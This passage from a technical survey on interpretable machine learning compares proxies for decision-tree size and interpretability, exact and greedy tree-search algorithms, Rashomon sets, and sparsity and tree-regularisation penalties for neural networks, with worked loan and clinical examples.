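Two-branch trees with shape functions were about as accurate at depth five as CART trees were at depth six. When a third branch was allowed, the trees were more accurate at depth four than CART trees were at depth six.

Upadhya and Cohen cite the animal survey to justify smaller trees, but its respondents never had to read a shape function. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that shape functions may take more effort to interpret than simple thresholds, and they leave human studies to future work. The existing human evidence is not encouraging. Survey respondents were divided over the combined attributes in the three-way animal trees, and named chunks slowed people down in the decision-set experiments.

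In a later paper, Upadhya and Cohen (2026), in *Literati*, put a price on what happens inside each test. They minimise

$$\operatorname{Err}(T) + \sum_{v} \big[\lambda + \alpha K(f_v)\big],$$

where Err is the number of wrong predictions, the sum runs over the tests v in the tree, and $K(f_v)$ is the number of points at which the shape function switches branches. An ordinary threshold has K = 1. The test on loan size switches at £2,000 and £50,000, so it costs λ + 2α, whereas two ordinary tests would cost 2λ + 2α. A test with twenty switches is no longer as cheap as one with a single switch. The user still has to decide how large α should be compared with λ, and this amounts to a claim about how many extra switches are as hard to read as one extra test. Researchers could estimate that ratio by timing people on both.

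Park and colleagues shorten paths by giving each test up to three or four branches. Each test still uses thresholds on one feature, so it might sort incomes into low, middle and high. They trained such trees on 21 datasets, limiting depth to four.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Average path length | Leaf count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-way trees | 0.832 | 2.95 | 20.6 |
| CART | 0.822 | 3.42 | 10.3 |
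| SPLIT, a near-optimal search for small trees | 0.790 | 2.54 | 6.1 |

Compared with CART, the multi-way trees were slightly more accurate and used about half a test fewer per case, but had twice as many leaves. On one dataset, MagicTelescope, they averaged 77 leaves to CART's 15, and the reduction was less than half a test. The extra branches explain only part of the shorter paths. When Park and colleagues raised their method's limit from two branches to three and held its other settings fixed, the average path fell only from 3.22 tests to 3.12, while the leaf count rose from 9.5 to 16.0. Accuracy rose from 0.820 to 0.833, so the main benefit of the extra branches was accuracy.

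The choice between $c_1$ and $c_2$ matters here. Weighted by cases, $c_1$ is the average path length, and the multi-way trees score lower than CART's. Under $c_2$, a CART tree with an average path of 3.42 scores 2 × 3.42 = 6.84. A multi-way tree with an average path of 2.95 scores lower only if the tests on its paths have fewer than about 2.3 branches on average. Park and colleagues let training switch off unneeded branches, so some tests may have only two branches. They say that neither path length nor leaf count alone shows that people can interpret a tree, and they too leave studies with people to future work.

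### Penalising branches

In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) keep the tests simple and change the shape of the tree instead. Their method is meant for users such as clinicians, who need to identify high-risk patients first. In a *falling tree*, whenever a test leads to a leaf on one side and to further tests on the other, the risk at that leaf must be at least as high as at any leaf below those further tests. Along any path, the highest-risk cases are therefore classified first.

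They also penalise a tree's *branching cost*, which is the number of tests whose branches both lead to another test. Tree A has a branching cost of 1, because both branches of its first test lead to another test. Tree B has a branching cost of 0, because each of its tests leads directly to at least one leaf. A tree like B is a *rule list*, which a person can read from top to bottom, stopping at the first rule that applies. A rule list with a hundred rules would still have a branching cost of 0, so Babbar and colleagues also limit the depth and require each leaf to hold a minimum share of the cases.

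They measured average path length separately for the positive cases, such as patients who died, because a clinician wants to find those quickly. This measure is $c_1$ with each leaf weighted by its share of the positive cases. They compared their falling trees with trees from TreeFARMS, an algorithm that penalises leaf count. Positive cases had shorter paths in the falling trees on 16 of the 22 datasets compared, though the differences were often small.

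Trees with shorter paths were sometimes considerably less accurate. For the mushroom data, the average positive case went through 2.51 tests instead of 3.63, but the error rate rose from 0.7% to 3.0%, and the share of positive cases that the trees missed rose from 1.4% to 3.4%. If the positive cases are poisonous mushrooms, few people would accept the extra misses to save about one test. On the Restaurant 20 dataset, the falling trees had both shorter paths for positive cases (1.65 tests against 2.31) and fewer errors (29.8% against 31.6%).

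Babbar and colleagues also built trees to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using records balanced so that half the patients had died. The best rule list was right for 66% of the test patients. Trees with a branching cost of one, two and three were right for 69%, 71% and 69%. XGBoost, which combines many trees and is much harder to follow, was right for 73%. A little branching therefore closed most of the accuracy gap between the rule list and XGBoost. No clinicians took part, so these results do not show whether a doctor would find the rule list or the tree with two branching tests quicker to use at the bedside.

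## Searching for the best small tree exactly

Whichever measure of size a researcher picks, an algorithm has to find a tree that is both accurate and small by that measure. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change to each number in the model would affect the error, then adjusts all the numbers to reduce the error. Gradient descent doesn't work for an ordinary decision tree.

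Suppose the lender's tree tests whether income is above £40,000, and no past applicant earned between £39,800 and £40,300. Moving the threshold within that gap changes no past applicant's decision, so the gradient of the error is zero. When the threshold crosses an applicant's income, that applicant's decision flips and the number of errors jumps. The choice of feature is also discrete, because no test lies halfway between income and missed payments. Some researchers smooth the tree so that they can use gradients, while others search through the possible trees directly.

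The number of possible trees grows very quickly with depth. If the lender has 20 yes/no features, the first test of a full depth-3 tree can use any of them. Each of the two tests below it has 19 options, because repeating a yes/no test on the same path is pointless, and each of the four tests on the third level has 18:

$$20 \times 19^2 \times 18^4 \approx 758 \text{ million}.$$

The predictions at the leaves don't add to the count because the best prediction for a leaf is the more common outcome among its cases. A computer that checked a million trees a second would check every three-level tree in 13 minutes. A fourth level adds eight tests with 17 options each, which brings the total to about 5 × 10¹⁸ trees. Checking them all would take the same computer about 168,000 years.

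### What the hardness results say

Hyafil and Rivest (1976), the usual citation for the difficulty of this search, studied a slightly different problem, as Adler and Heeringa (2005) point out in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees*. Given a set of items and a set of yes/no tests, the tree must put each item at its own leaf, as in a field guide for identifying plants, while minimising the average number of tests per item. Hyafil and Rivest proved that this problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the input's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

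The lender wants the smallest tree that gets two outcomes right for many applicants, so it doesn't need a separate leaf for each applicant. For the identification problem, where each item does need its own leaf, Adler and Heeringa analyze a simple algorithm that always picks the test that divides the items most evenly. With n items, its average number of tests is at most ln(n) + 1 times the minimum, which is a factor of 7.9 for 1,000 items. For the lender's problem, they cite a result by Alekhnovich and colleagues that rules out a similar guarantee, given a widely believed assumption about NP-complete problems. If the smallest correct tree has s leaves, no fast algorithm can always find a correct tree with at most s² leaves, or s³, or any other fixed power of s.

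Finding a small tree is still hard when the tree is allowed some errors. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) shows that finding one even mildly correlated with the data is intractable if certain problems about error-correcting codes are as hard as they seem. This holds even when some small tree fits the data perfectly.

These results concern the worst case as the problem grows, and they explain why exact algorithms can slow down sharply when someone adds features or levels. A lender with 20 features and a depth limit of three can still find the best tree in minutes, even by checking every tree.

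### Growing a tree one test at a time

Most software avoids the full search by building the tree greedily, meaning that it picks the best-looking test at each point and never revises it. The two best-known greedy algorithms are CART and C4.5, and both follow roughly these steps:

1. Start with all the training cases.
2. For every feature and threshold, calculate how mixed the outcomes would be in the two groups that the test creates.
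3. Keep the test that leaves the groups least mixed, and send the cases down its two branches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each branch until its cases all have the same outcome or the tree reaches a size limit. Each leaf then predicts its most common outcome.

CART usually measures how mixed a group is by its *Gini impurity*. For a group of n cases, of which a share p have one of the two outcomes, the weighted version is

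$$n\left(1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2\right).$$

It is zero if every case has the same outcome and highest if the outcomes are evenly split. C4.5 uses a similar measure based on entropy.

Counting errors often fails to distinguish a useful test from a useless one, although it seems the more natural measure. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants repaid their loans, and a test splits the 100 into one group of 50 who all repaid and another of 50 in which 30 did. The majority prediction is "repaid" in both groups, so there are 20 errors before the test and 20 after it. The Gini impurity falls from 32 to 24 because the test has isolated a group with no defaults. Gini impurity is therefore itself a proxy for accuracy, used because a greedy algorithm needs some sign of progress at every step.

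Even Gini impurity gives no such sign if two features matter only in combination. Suppose the lender has 400 past applications and knows, for each one, whether the applicant already has a loan with the lender and whether the application is to refinance a loan with the lender. A customer with a loan is allowed to refinance it but not to take out a second one, and an applicant without a loan has nothing to refinance.

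| | Applies to refinance | Applies for a new loan |
|---|---|---|
| Already has a loan | 100 approved | 100 refused |
| Has no loan | 100 refused | 100 approved |

The lender refuses an application if exactly one of the two facts is true, a pattern called *exclusive-or*. A tree with three tests reproduces every decision, but the first test does not reduce the impurity by itself. Whichever fact is tested first, each branch contains 100 approvals and 100 refusals, so the impurity stays at 200.

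If we add a third feature, income above £40,000, that agrees with the decision in 55% of cases, testing it lowers the impurity to 198, so a greedy algorithm picks it first. If the other two features are still uninformative on their own within each income group, the second level can't improve on this. A greedy tree of depth two then gets 180 of the 400 decisions wrong, while the best tree of the same depth gets none wrong. With more levels the greedy tree could correct these errors, but it would have to repeat the same tests under both income branches, which would add leaves.

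### Setting a price on leaves

To search for the best tree, an algorithm needs a single number by which to compare trees. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, use

$$R(T) = \text{error}(T) + \lambda \times \text{leaves}(T),$$

where the error is the share of training cases that tree T gets wrong. This is the regulariser from the first section with leaf count as the penalty, and λ is the price of a leaf. Suppose the lender's best trees with 2, 4 and 8 leaves have errors of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.14.

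| λ | 2 leaves | 4 leaves | 8 leaves | Chosen tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.202 | 0.154 | 0.148 | 8 leaves |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 4 leaves |
| 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 2 leaves |

Going from two leaves to four lowers the error by 0.05, or 0.025 per added leaf, while going from four to eight lowers it by only 0.0025 per added leaf. Of these three trees, the one with four leaves is "optimal" for any λ between 0.0025 and 0.025. Moving λ outside that range makes a different tree "optimal", even though it changes neither the data nor anyone's ability to read a tree.

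### Ruling out trees without checking them

Hu and colleagues minimise this objective with OSDT, a *branch and bound* algorithm. It grows trees by splitting leaves, and marks some leaves as finished, so they won't be split further. Errors in finished leaves are permanent, and further splits can only add leaves. So the error from the finished leaves, plus λ times the current number of leaves, is a lower bound on the objective of every tree that could grow from the current tree. If that bound is no better than the objective of the best complete tree found so far, the algorithm can discard all of those trees at once.

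With 1,000 applicants and λ = 0.01, the four-leaf tree above is the best so far, with an objective of 0.19. A three-leaf partial tree whose finished leaves misclassify 165 applicants has a bound of 0.165 + 0.03 = 0.195, so no tree grown from it can beat 0.19. If the finished leaves misclassified only 155, the bound would be 0.185, which is below 0.19. But any further growth would add at least one leaf and raise the bound to at least 0.195, so the algorithm needs to score only the three-leaf tree itself.

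The price of a leaf implies several other limits. With the same 1,000 applicants and λ = 0.01:

- A test is worth having only if at least 20 applicants reach it.
- Each leaf must classify at least 10 applicants correctly.
- A test whose two branches both end in leaves must remove at least 10 errors.
- No optimal tree can have more than 0.19 / 0.01 = 19 leaves, because 19 leaves already cost as much as the best tree so far.

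The third limit is the rule, described earlier, that a leaf must remove enough errors to offset the penalty for adding it. This rule doesn't apply to tests higher up the tree. In the exclusive-or example, the first test removes no errors, but the two below it remove 100 each. The exact algorithm therefore can't reject a test for removing too few errors until it has considered what could follow. A greedy algorithm doesn't look ahead in this way, so it is fast but can miss the best tree.

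Another of OSDT's bounds uses applicants who have identical features but different outcomes, since every tree must get some of them wrong. Hu and colleagues found this bound and the one that looks a leaf ahead the most useful, as each cut the time to the optimum at least a hundredfold. They tested OSDT on seven datasets and found that existing methods often, but not always, produced trees at or close to the optimum. On one small artificial dataset, OSDT found a tree that was 100% accurate. BinOCT, which always fills in every branch down to a chosen depth, returned one that was 91% accurate and had two useless tests.

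An exact search spends much of its time proving that a tree is the best. In a test on reoffending records with 12 features, OSDT found the optimal tree after about 5% of its running time and spent the rest ruling out alternatives. Someone who didn't need the proof could have stopped the search early.

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), which introduced GOSDT, keeps OSDT's limit on leaves. GOSDT also uses *dynamic programming*, which means it solves small problems once and reuses the answers. For example, applicants with a missed payment and a high income form the same group whichever fact the tree tests first, so the algorithm stores the best subtree for that group and looks it up the next time. MurTree also uses dynamic programming, but it limits the number of tests instead of penalizing each leaf, and it has a particularly fast routine for subtrees of depth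 two.

An older approach is integer programming. The researcher represents every choice in the tree as a 0-or-1 variable and the rules of a valid tree as constraints, then gives the problem to a general-purpose solver. This makes it easy to add constraints, but it has been slow. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first algorithms for optimal trees could handle only a few hundred cases, while the best dynamic programming ones now handle hundreds of thousands. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) points out that stopping a dynamic programming search early can leave a tree that is worse than a greedy one. OSDT avoids this by starting with CART's tree as its best so far, so by its own objective it never does worse than CART on the training data.

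### Searching fully only near the root

In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), Babbar, McTavish and colleagues observe that near-optimal trees tend to look greedy near their leaves. A bad test affects only the cases that reach it, which is all of them at the top of the tree but few near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore tries every combination of tests down to a chosen *lookahead depth* and assumes greedy choices below it. After choosing the top of the tree, it replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees.

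For trees of depth five, a lookahead of two is fastest. Doubling the number of features then multiplies the worst-case work by about 8, compared with 32 for a full search. A simpler version, LicketySPLIT, looks ahead by a single test, then repeats the process in each branch. Doubling the features multiplies its work by 4.

On a dataset of bicycle rentals, GOSDT took around 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one. SPLIT was often over 100 times faster than other methods, and Babbar and colleagues describe the loss in performance as negligible. When the penalty for each leaf was high, SPLIT could be slower than GOSDT, but every method then finished in about a second.

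Babbar and colleagues also prove that for any depth limit there are data on which SPLIT is almost always right and a greedy tree does barely better than guessing. Looking ahead helps with cases such as an exclusive-or pattern among the first few tests. But if the pattern lies deeper than the lookahead, the greedy estimates below that level could still lead SPLIT to choose the wrong tests at the top.

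SPLIT had lower balanced accuracy than CART in the comparison by Park and colleagues in the previous section, but its trees were smaller. SPLIT minimises unweighted classification error plus a penalty for each leaf, so it can find a nearly optimal tree for that objective and still score poorly on balanced accuracy.

### Whether optimal trees beat greedy ones

Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees are more accurate than greedy ones on new data. Van der Linden and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to how the experiments were set up. Papers whose results favoured optimal trees had usually held CART to the same depth limit, while those whose results favoured CART had let it grow deeper. Some papers had also failed to tune one of the methods.

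They ran their own comparison on 109 datasets with two outcomes each, using STreeD, which some of them had developed. When both methods were tuned and had the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate than CART's by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART was marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. These are averages, and Babbar and colleagues cite a study in which the gap on some datasets was as large as 10 points.

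The two methods still differed with more data. When van der Linden and colleagues generated data from trees with eight leaves, both methods eventually predicted perfectly, but CART used 11 leaves. With a depth limit of four, one more than the depth of the true trees, CART's accuracy plateaued at 98% even with more data. On 10,000 training cases from electricity price records, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred.

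Optimal trees did not fit noise more than greedy ones when their size was tuned, although several researchers had feared they would. Without tuning, they did so on small samples.

Exact search therefore helps mostly by finding smaller trees at a given accuracy. Whether this helps people depends on what they do with the tree. Van der Linden and colleagues describe an early study by Murthy and Salzberg (1995), who built greedy trees for artificial data and compared them with the true trees that had generated the data. The longest path in the greedy trees was about twice as long as in the true trees, but the average path length was very close. A clerk who classifies one applicant at a time might hardly notice the difference, but an auditor who has to read the whole tree would notice it.

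Van der Linden and colleagues also tested whether optimal trees should minimise Gini impurity, as greedy ones do. Greedy trees were significantly more accurate on new data when they minimised Gini impurity or a similar measure instead of errors, but optimal trees were significantly more accurate when they minimised errors directly. The proxy helped greedy trees only because greedy search chooses each split without considering later ones.

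### How the search shapes the proxy

An exact algorithm guarantees the best tree for a given λ, the penalty per leaf, but it can't determine what λ should be. Researchers usually choose λ by its effect on predictions. Breiman and Stone, in *Machine Learning Classic* (a technical report republished in 2016), already set their penalty on leaves by splitting the data or by cross-validation, and van der Linden and colleagues also recommend cross-validation. The tree size that predicts best may be larger or smaller than the size people can use.

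Van der Linden and colleagues compared five ways of controlling tree size, including a limit on depth, a limit on the number of tests, a penalty per leaf and a minimum number of cases per leaf. They found no significant differences in accuracy, but the depth limit and the minimum number of cases per leaf produced somewhat larger trees. The choice of method can therefore affect how much people have to read even when accuracy is similar.

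Computing time also affects the choice of the penalty λ, because a higher λ lets the algorithm discard more trees. Van der Linden and colleagues note that GOSDT's developers recommend setting λ to at least one divided by the number of cases to speed up training, and that this can exclude larger, more accurate trees.

Setting λ from human data requires knowing how much harm an extra leaf does. If the lender found that each leaf led staff to misapply the tree to another 0.5% of applicants, a λ of 0.005 would make the objective roughly the total share of wrong decisions made by the tree and staff together. In the example above, this would favour the four-leaf tree. The existing experiments do not provide such a figure. In the animal survey, extra leaves slowed people down but had no significant effect on their accuracy, so the lender would also have to weigh staff time against wrong decisions.

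Exact search is also easier with measures that add up across branches. A tree's leaf count is the number of leaves in its left branch plus the number in its right branch, so an algorithm can find the best left branch without considering the right one. Average path length adds up in a similar way, since each test contributes the share of cases that reach it. But a test that few cases reach would add almost nothing to the average, so the algorithm could probably discard far fewer trees. The number of different features in a tree doesn't add up this way. If the right branch already tests an applicant's savings, a savings test in the left branch adds no new feature, so the algorithm can't solve the two branches separately.

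People's ratings give some support to leaf count as a proxy for interpretability, but much less to the usual limit on depth. Researchers limit depth mainly because the search would otherwise take too long. Babbar and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2018), who modelled people's ratings of decision trees and found that deep trees seemed more interpretable than shallow ones with the same number of leaves. If so, a depth limit can exclude trees that people would prefer. SPLIT makes deeper searches practical, which reduces the need for a tight limit.

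Many of the fast algorithms accept only yes/no features, so researchers first *binarise* the data by turning each numeric feature into a set of yes/no questions. Van der Linden and colleagues used ten thresholds per numeric feature, so income would become ten features, such as "above £38,000" and "above £43,000". A tree that tested both would use two binary features but only one original feature. The number of features a tree uses therefore depends on whether the researcher counts them before or after binarising.

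Binarising can also change the leaf count. If the real cut-off is £40,000 and the nearest available thresholds are £38,000 and £43,000, the tree either misclassifies some applicants between them or uses other features, and more leaves, to separate those applicants. Unordered categories can also add leaves. If the lender has ten branch offices and wants to treat three of them differently from the rest, a tree that can test for only one office at a time needs three tests and four leaves for what a person would call one question.

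Adding more thresholds reduces the first problem but enlarges the search. Eight numeric features with ten thresholds each make 80 yes/no features, which raises the number of full depth-3 trees from 758 million to about 18 trillion, although many of those are redundant. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) shortens the search by using a larger model made of many trees to guess which thresholds and bounds are worth trying, so the resulting tree is optimal only relative to those guesses.

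The choice of thresholds may not matter much for average accuracy. Van der Linden and colleagues tried other ways of binarising and saw no significant effect on their conclusions, and a smaller comparison on the original numbers gave similar results. But one tree can split applicants at £38,000 and another, equally accurate, at £40,000, and a loan officer may find only one of those cut-offs sensible.

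### Listing every near-optimal tree

Many different trees usually score almost as well as the best one. The *Rashomon set*, which takes its name from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, contains all of them. For the penalised objective, it consists of every tree within the depth limit for which

$$R(T) \leq R(T^*) + \varepsilon,$$

where T* is the best tree and ε is the loss that the user will tolerate. In the earlier example with λ = 0.01, the four-leaf tree scores 0.19 and the others 0.22. With ε = 0.03, all three belong to the set, along with any other tree that scores 0.22 or less. Someone who dislikes the four-leaf tree can see exactly what an alternative would cost.

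*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, which finds the complete Rashomon set for yes/no features. Earlier methods had listed only greedy trees or a small part of the set. The search is slow because the algorithm can't stop once it has found the best tree, so Babbar and colleagues built a faster approximation, RESPLIT. For the reoffending records, building the set ten times on resampled data took 152 seconds with the full method and 18 seconds with RESPLIT. For the bicycle rentals, it took 14,330 seconds with the full method and 194 seconds with RESPLIT.

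In some cases, the faster search was less accurate. For the bicycle data, 370 of the 380 trees that RESPLIT listed belonged to the set. On a dataset about HIV, only 243 of 460 did, although nearly all the rest missed the cut-off by no more than 0.01. These errors are tolerable if the purpose is to offer people reasonable alternatives, but less so if an auditor wants to claim that every tree within a certain margin uses a particular feature.

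Binarising numeric features also restricts the set of near-optimal trees. *ArborEnum* (2026) introduces an algorithm that lists these trees directly from numeric features, and reports that coarse thresholds can miss many of them and some important features. A lender using a set built on coarse thresholds might wrongly conclude that no good tree uses savings, because the thresholds left out the right cut-off for savings.

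With the full set of near-optimal trees, an auditor can also count how many start with each feature, instead of inferring the lender's priorities from the first test of a single tree. Researchers can use the set to apply measures that were too awkward to optimise. They can search by leaf count, then sort the results by average path length, remove trees that use a feature staff don't understand, or reject those in which a missed payment counts in an applicant's favour.

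People can't compare hundreds of trees, so it matters which ones they see first. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes an algorithm that produces the trees one at a time, from the best objective value to the worst, and stops at a number the user sets. The lender could ask for the first fifty, filter them, and give staff the remaining few to try on real applications. But the order still depends on error and leaf count. With λ = 0.01, staff would never see a 12-leaf tree with short paths and familiar features unless its error were 0.10 or less, the level needed to come within 0.03 of the best tree's objective value.

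## Training toward sparse or tree-like models with gradients

Exact search works for a small tree over a few dozen yes/no features. A hospital that predicts from hourly measurements may prefer a neural network with 40,000 weights, which has too many possible settings to search. Such networks learn by gradient descent, which can't use a count of features or tests directly. Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate*, a smooth function that replaces the count. The count is already a proxy for human understanding, and the surrogate may not match the count. A model can have a low surrogate score and still use many features or need a large tree.

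### Penalising the size of the weights

The usual surrogate for L0 is the *L1 penalty*, which adds up the absolute values of the weights:

$$\|w\|_1 = \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The L1 norm depends on how large the weights are as well as how many are nonzero. A model with weights (3, 0, 0) uses one feature and has an L1 norm of 3, while a model with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) uses three features and has an L1 norm of 1.5. If both models predicted equally well, training with an L1 penalty would select the one with three features.

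L1 is popular anyway because it produces exact zeros. Take a single weight w whose best value without a penalty is a, and minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-a)^2 + \lambda |w|.$$

The slope of the L1 penalty has size λ however small the weight gets, so a weight ends at exactly zero if a is between −λ and λ. Any other weight moves towards zero by λ. An L2 penalty, ½λw², flattens near zero, so it only shrinks the weight to a/(1 + λ). An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for each non-zero weight, whatever its size. With λ = 0.6, the results are as follows.

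| Best weight without a penalty | With L0 | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.875 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3125 |

Here L1 keeps the same feature as L0 but shrinks its weight by 0.6. Lowering λ reduces this shrinkage but also keeps more small weights. A common remedy is to use L1 only to choose the features, then refit their weights without a penalty.

L1 also depends on units. The lender's linear score has a weight of 1 on income in tens of thousands of pounds and −2 on missed payments, so its L1 is 3. With income in thousands, the weight on income becomes 0.1 and the L1 falls to 2.1, though every decision stays the same. Researchers therefore usually put all features on a common scale first. Louizos and colleagues avoid the problem by smoothing the count of nonzero weights instead. They give each weight a random gate that can close completely, and penalise the expected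 number of open gates.

Even an exact count of a neural network's weights is a poor guide to whether a person could follow its predictions. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) trained a network to separate points above a parabola from points below it. Strong L1 and L2 penalties turned the curved boundary into a straight line, which predicted badly. Neither penalty, at any strength, gave both good predictions and behaviour that a small tree could reproduce.

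### Making a network resemble a small tree

Craven and Shavlik (1996) fitted decision trees to the predictions of finished neural networks. Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's behaviour simple, so a tree that copies it faithfully may be enormous. Wu and colleagues therefore penalise the size of that tree while the network is still learning, a method they call *tree regularisation*:

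1. Run the network on the training cases and record its yes/no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions, not to the true outcomes, and prune it.
3. Calculate the tree's average path length, Ω(W), where W is the network's full set of weights.
4. Train a small second network to estimate Ω(W) directly from W.
5. Add λ times this estimate to the main network's training objective, continue training, and update the second network at intervals.

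Steps 2 and 3 have no useful gradient, because a slight change to W usually leaves the tree as it was. The second network is the surrogate, and it is smooth. Its parameters ξ minimise the squared error over J earlier sets of weights, plus a small penalty on ξ:

$$\min_{\xi} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \big(\Omega(W_j) - \hat{\Omega}(W_j; \xi)\big)^2 + \epsilon \|\xi\|_2^2.$$

Average path length was chosen over node count to avoid penalising a tree that is quick to use for most cases but needs long paths for a few outliers. The timed results of the animal survey support this choice. But training lowers only an estimate of the tree's average path length, and the tree is built greedily and only approximates the network. A shorter estimated path could come from a simpler network, a lucky choice of splits, or an error in the estimate.

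They tested the method on hourly hospital records of 35 vital signs and laboratory results from 11,786 patients with sepsis. The main model was a GRU, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary in a set of "states". It predicted five outcomes, including death within 90 days and the need for mechanical ventilation. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The path length is the total over the five outcomes.

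| Model | AUC, 90-day death | AUC, ventilation | Total average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree trained on the outcomes | 0.702 | 0.851 | 76.2 |
| GRU, 100 states, no penalty | 0.727 | 0.878 | 94.2 |
| GRU, 100 states, λ = 70 | 0.738 | 0.881 | 61.0 |
| GRU, 100 states, λ = 2,000 | 0.717 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| GRU, 100 states, λ = 5,000 | 0.655 | 0.675 | 26.1 |
| GRU, 100 states, λ = 8,000 | 0.524 | 0.503 | 13.4 |
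| GRU, 5 states, no penalty | 0.730 | 0.880 | 45.4 |

A moderate penalty cut the path length by a third without hurting the predictions, and the resulting network had shorter paths and better predictions than the ordinary decision tree. Stronger penalties made the predictions worse. At a total path length of 13.4, or fewer than three tests per outcome, the network was barely better than guessing.

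The last row weakens the case for the method. A network with five states and no tree penalty had shorter paths than the large network at λ = 2,000 and predicted both outcomes better. For these patients, a researcher could have gotten a simpler model just by making the network smaller. The test set had only 294 patients, so small differences in AUC could be due to chance, but the gap for ventilation is larger, at 0.046.

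The results were the opposite on the HIV records, which covered 53,236 patients. The five-state network predicted death with an AUC of only 0.681 and had a total path length of 58.3. A 100-state network with λ = 5,000 had a higher AUC, 0.758, and a shorter total path length, 23.9. An ordinary decision tree had a similar AUC, 0.760, but its total path length was 62.2.

The researchers also built a hybrid in which a hidden Markov model, which assigns each time step to one of a few hidden states, makes the basic prediction and a GRU corrects it. They applied the tree penalty only to the GRU's part. On an artificial dataset, the strongest penalty left the GRU contributing nothing, and the hybrid had an average path length of zero with an AUC of 0.936. The Markov model alone had the same AUC, but a tree fitted to its predictions had an average path length of 25.6. The path length of zero is correct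 for the GRU's part, but anyone simulating the whole model still has to work out the hidden states.

### How far the tree speaks for the network

A doctor can learn about the network from the tree only to the extent that the two models' predictions agree. For sepsis, this agreement, called fidelity, ranged from 81% of test examples for death in hospital to 93% for one of the blood-pressure drug outcomes. It ranged from 84% to 93% for HIV and was 85% for a task on recorded speech.

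High fidelity can be easy to achieve when an outcome is rare. If a network predicts "no" for 93% of patients, a tree that has no tests and always predicts "no" agrees with it 93% of the time. Interpreting a fidelity score therefore requires knowing how well this trivial tree would do.

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, argue that perfect fidelity between the tree and the network would be undesirable, because the network ought to do better than a simple tree on difficult cases. If it does, the tree explains the network least reliably for the patients whose predictions a doctor most needs explained. A hospital could at least run both models and flag the patients on whom they disagree.

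The checks with clinicians were informal. A sepsis specialist looked at trees from the network with λ = 2,000 and said they helped him decide whether to trust it. He thought it sensible that the ventilation tree used four measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital puzzled him because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some patients with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. Such feedback is useful to an auditor, but it is mostly evidence that the trees help experts judge plausibility and find faults. For the later work, a physician who treats HIV was able to simulate the logic of the trees, but there were no timings, error counts or comparisons with longer trees. Feedback from one or two experts at ease with short trees can't show that lowering average path length made the trees easier to understand.

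### When the surrogate fails

*Beyond Sparsity* reported stable results under a strong penalty. On artificial data, seven of ten runs from different starting weights ended in trees with exactly the same structure. But *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) reported that the surrogate's accuracy depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often ended in different solutions, which made the method unreliable.

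There are several reasons for this. The sepsis network had 41,400 weights, but each training step yields only one new example for the surrogate. The usual software for fitting trees also chooses features partly at random, so the same network can have a different path length each time a tree is fitted. Redundant tests can make the paths longer. And if the main network learns too fast, the surrogate only memorises recent path lengths, and the true length swings between high and low.

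Wu and colleagues dealt with these problems by creating extra examples from random mixtures of recent weights, fixing the random choices in tree fitting and pruning every tree. Fixing the random choices cut the surrogate's mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.024 and its largest squared error from 1.73 to 0.37 (from an error of roughly 1.3 tests to 0.6). In one demonstration, the penalty had practically no effect without the extra examples. A researcher watching only the surrogate would miss this, so the path length to report is the one from a freshly fitted tree.

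The same paper also replaces the single tree with one for each of several *regions*, such as surgical and medical patients. This matches how doctors already divide their patients, but the trees' path lengths must then be combined into one penalty. Suppose two regions have lengths of 2 and 8. If the penalty is their sum, cutting the first to zero lowers it as much as cutting the second to 6, so the easiest way to lower it may be to give every patient in the simple region the same prediction. The researchers saw this happen. They therefore tried penalising only the largest length, which they call an L0 penalty although it is a maximum rather than a count. This made training about nine times longer, so they settled on *sparsemax*, a smoother rule that penalises a few of the most complex regions at once.

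In a test with five rectangles side by side, each in its own region, they obtained the following results.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Average path length within a region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for everything | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Maximum over regions | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Sparsemax over regions | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The example favours regional trees because the researchers drew the regions to fit the pattern. On four public datasets they used a clustering algorithm to form the regions, and regional penalties again gave better predictions at short path lengths. Yet they say people must be able to understand the regions, and a cluster found by an algorithm may have no obvious meaning. In the hospital tasks, clinicians helped define the regions. A doctor with one patient needs only one short tree, but an auditor has to read all of them, and average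 path length within a region does not count that extra work.

### Soft trees and straight-through gradients

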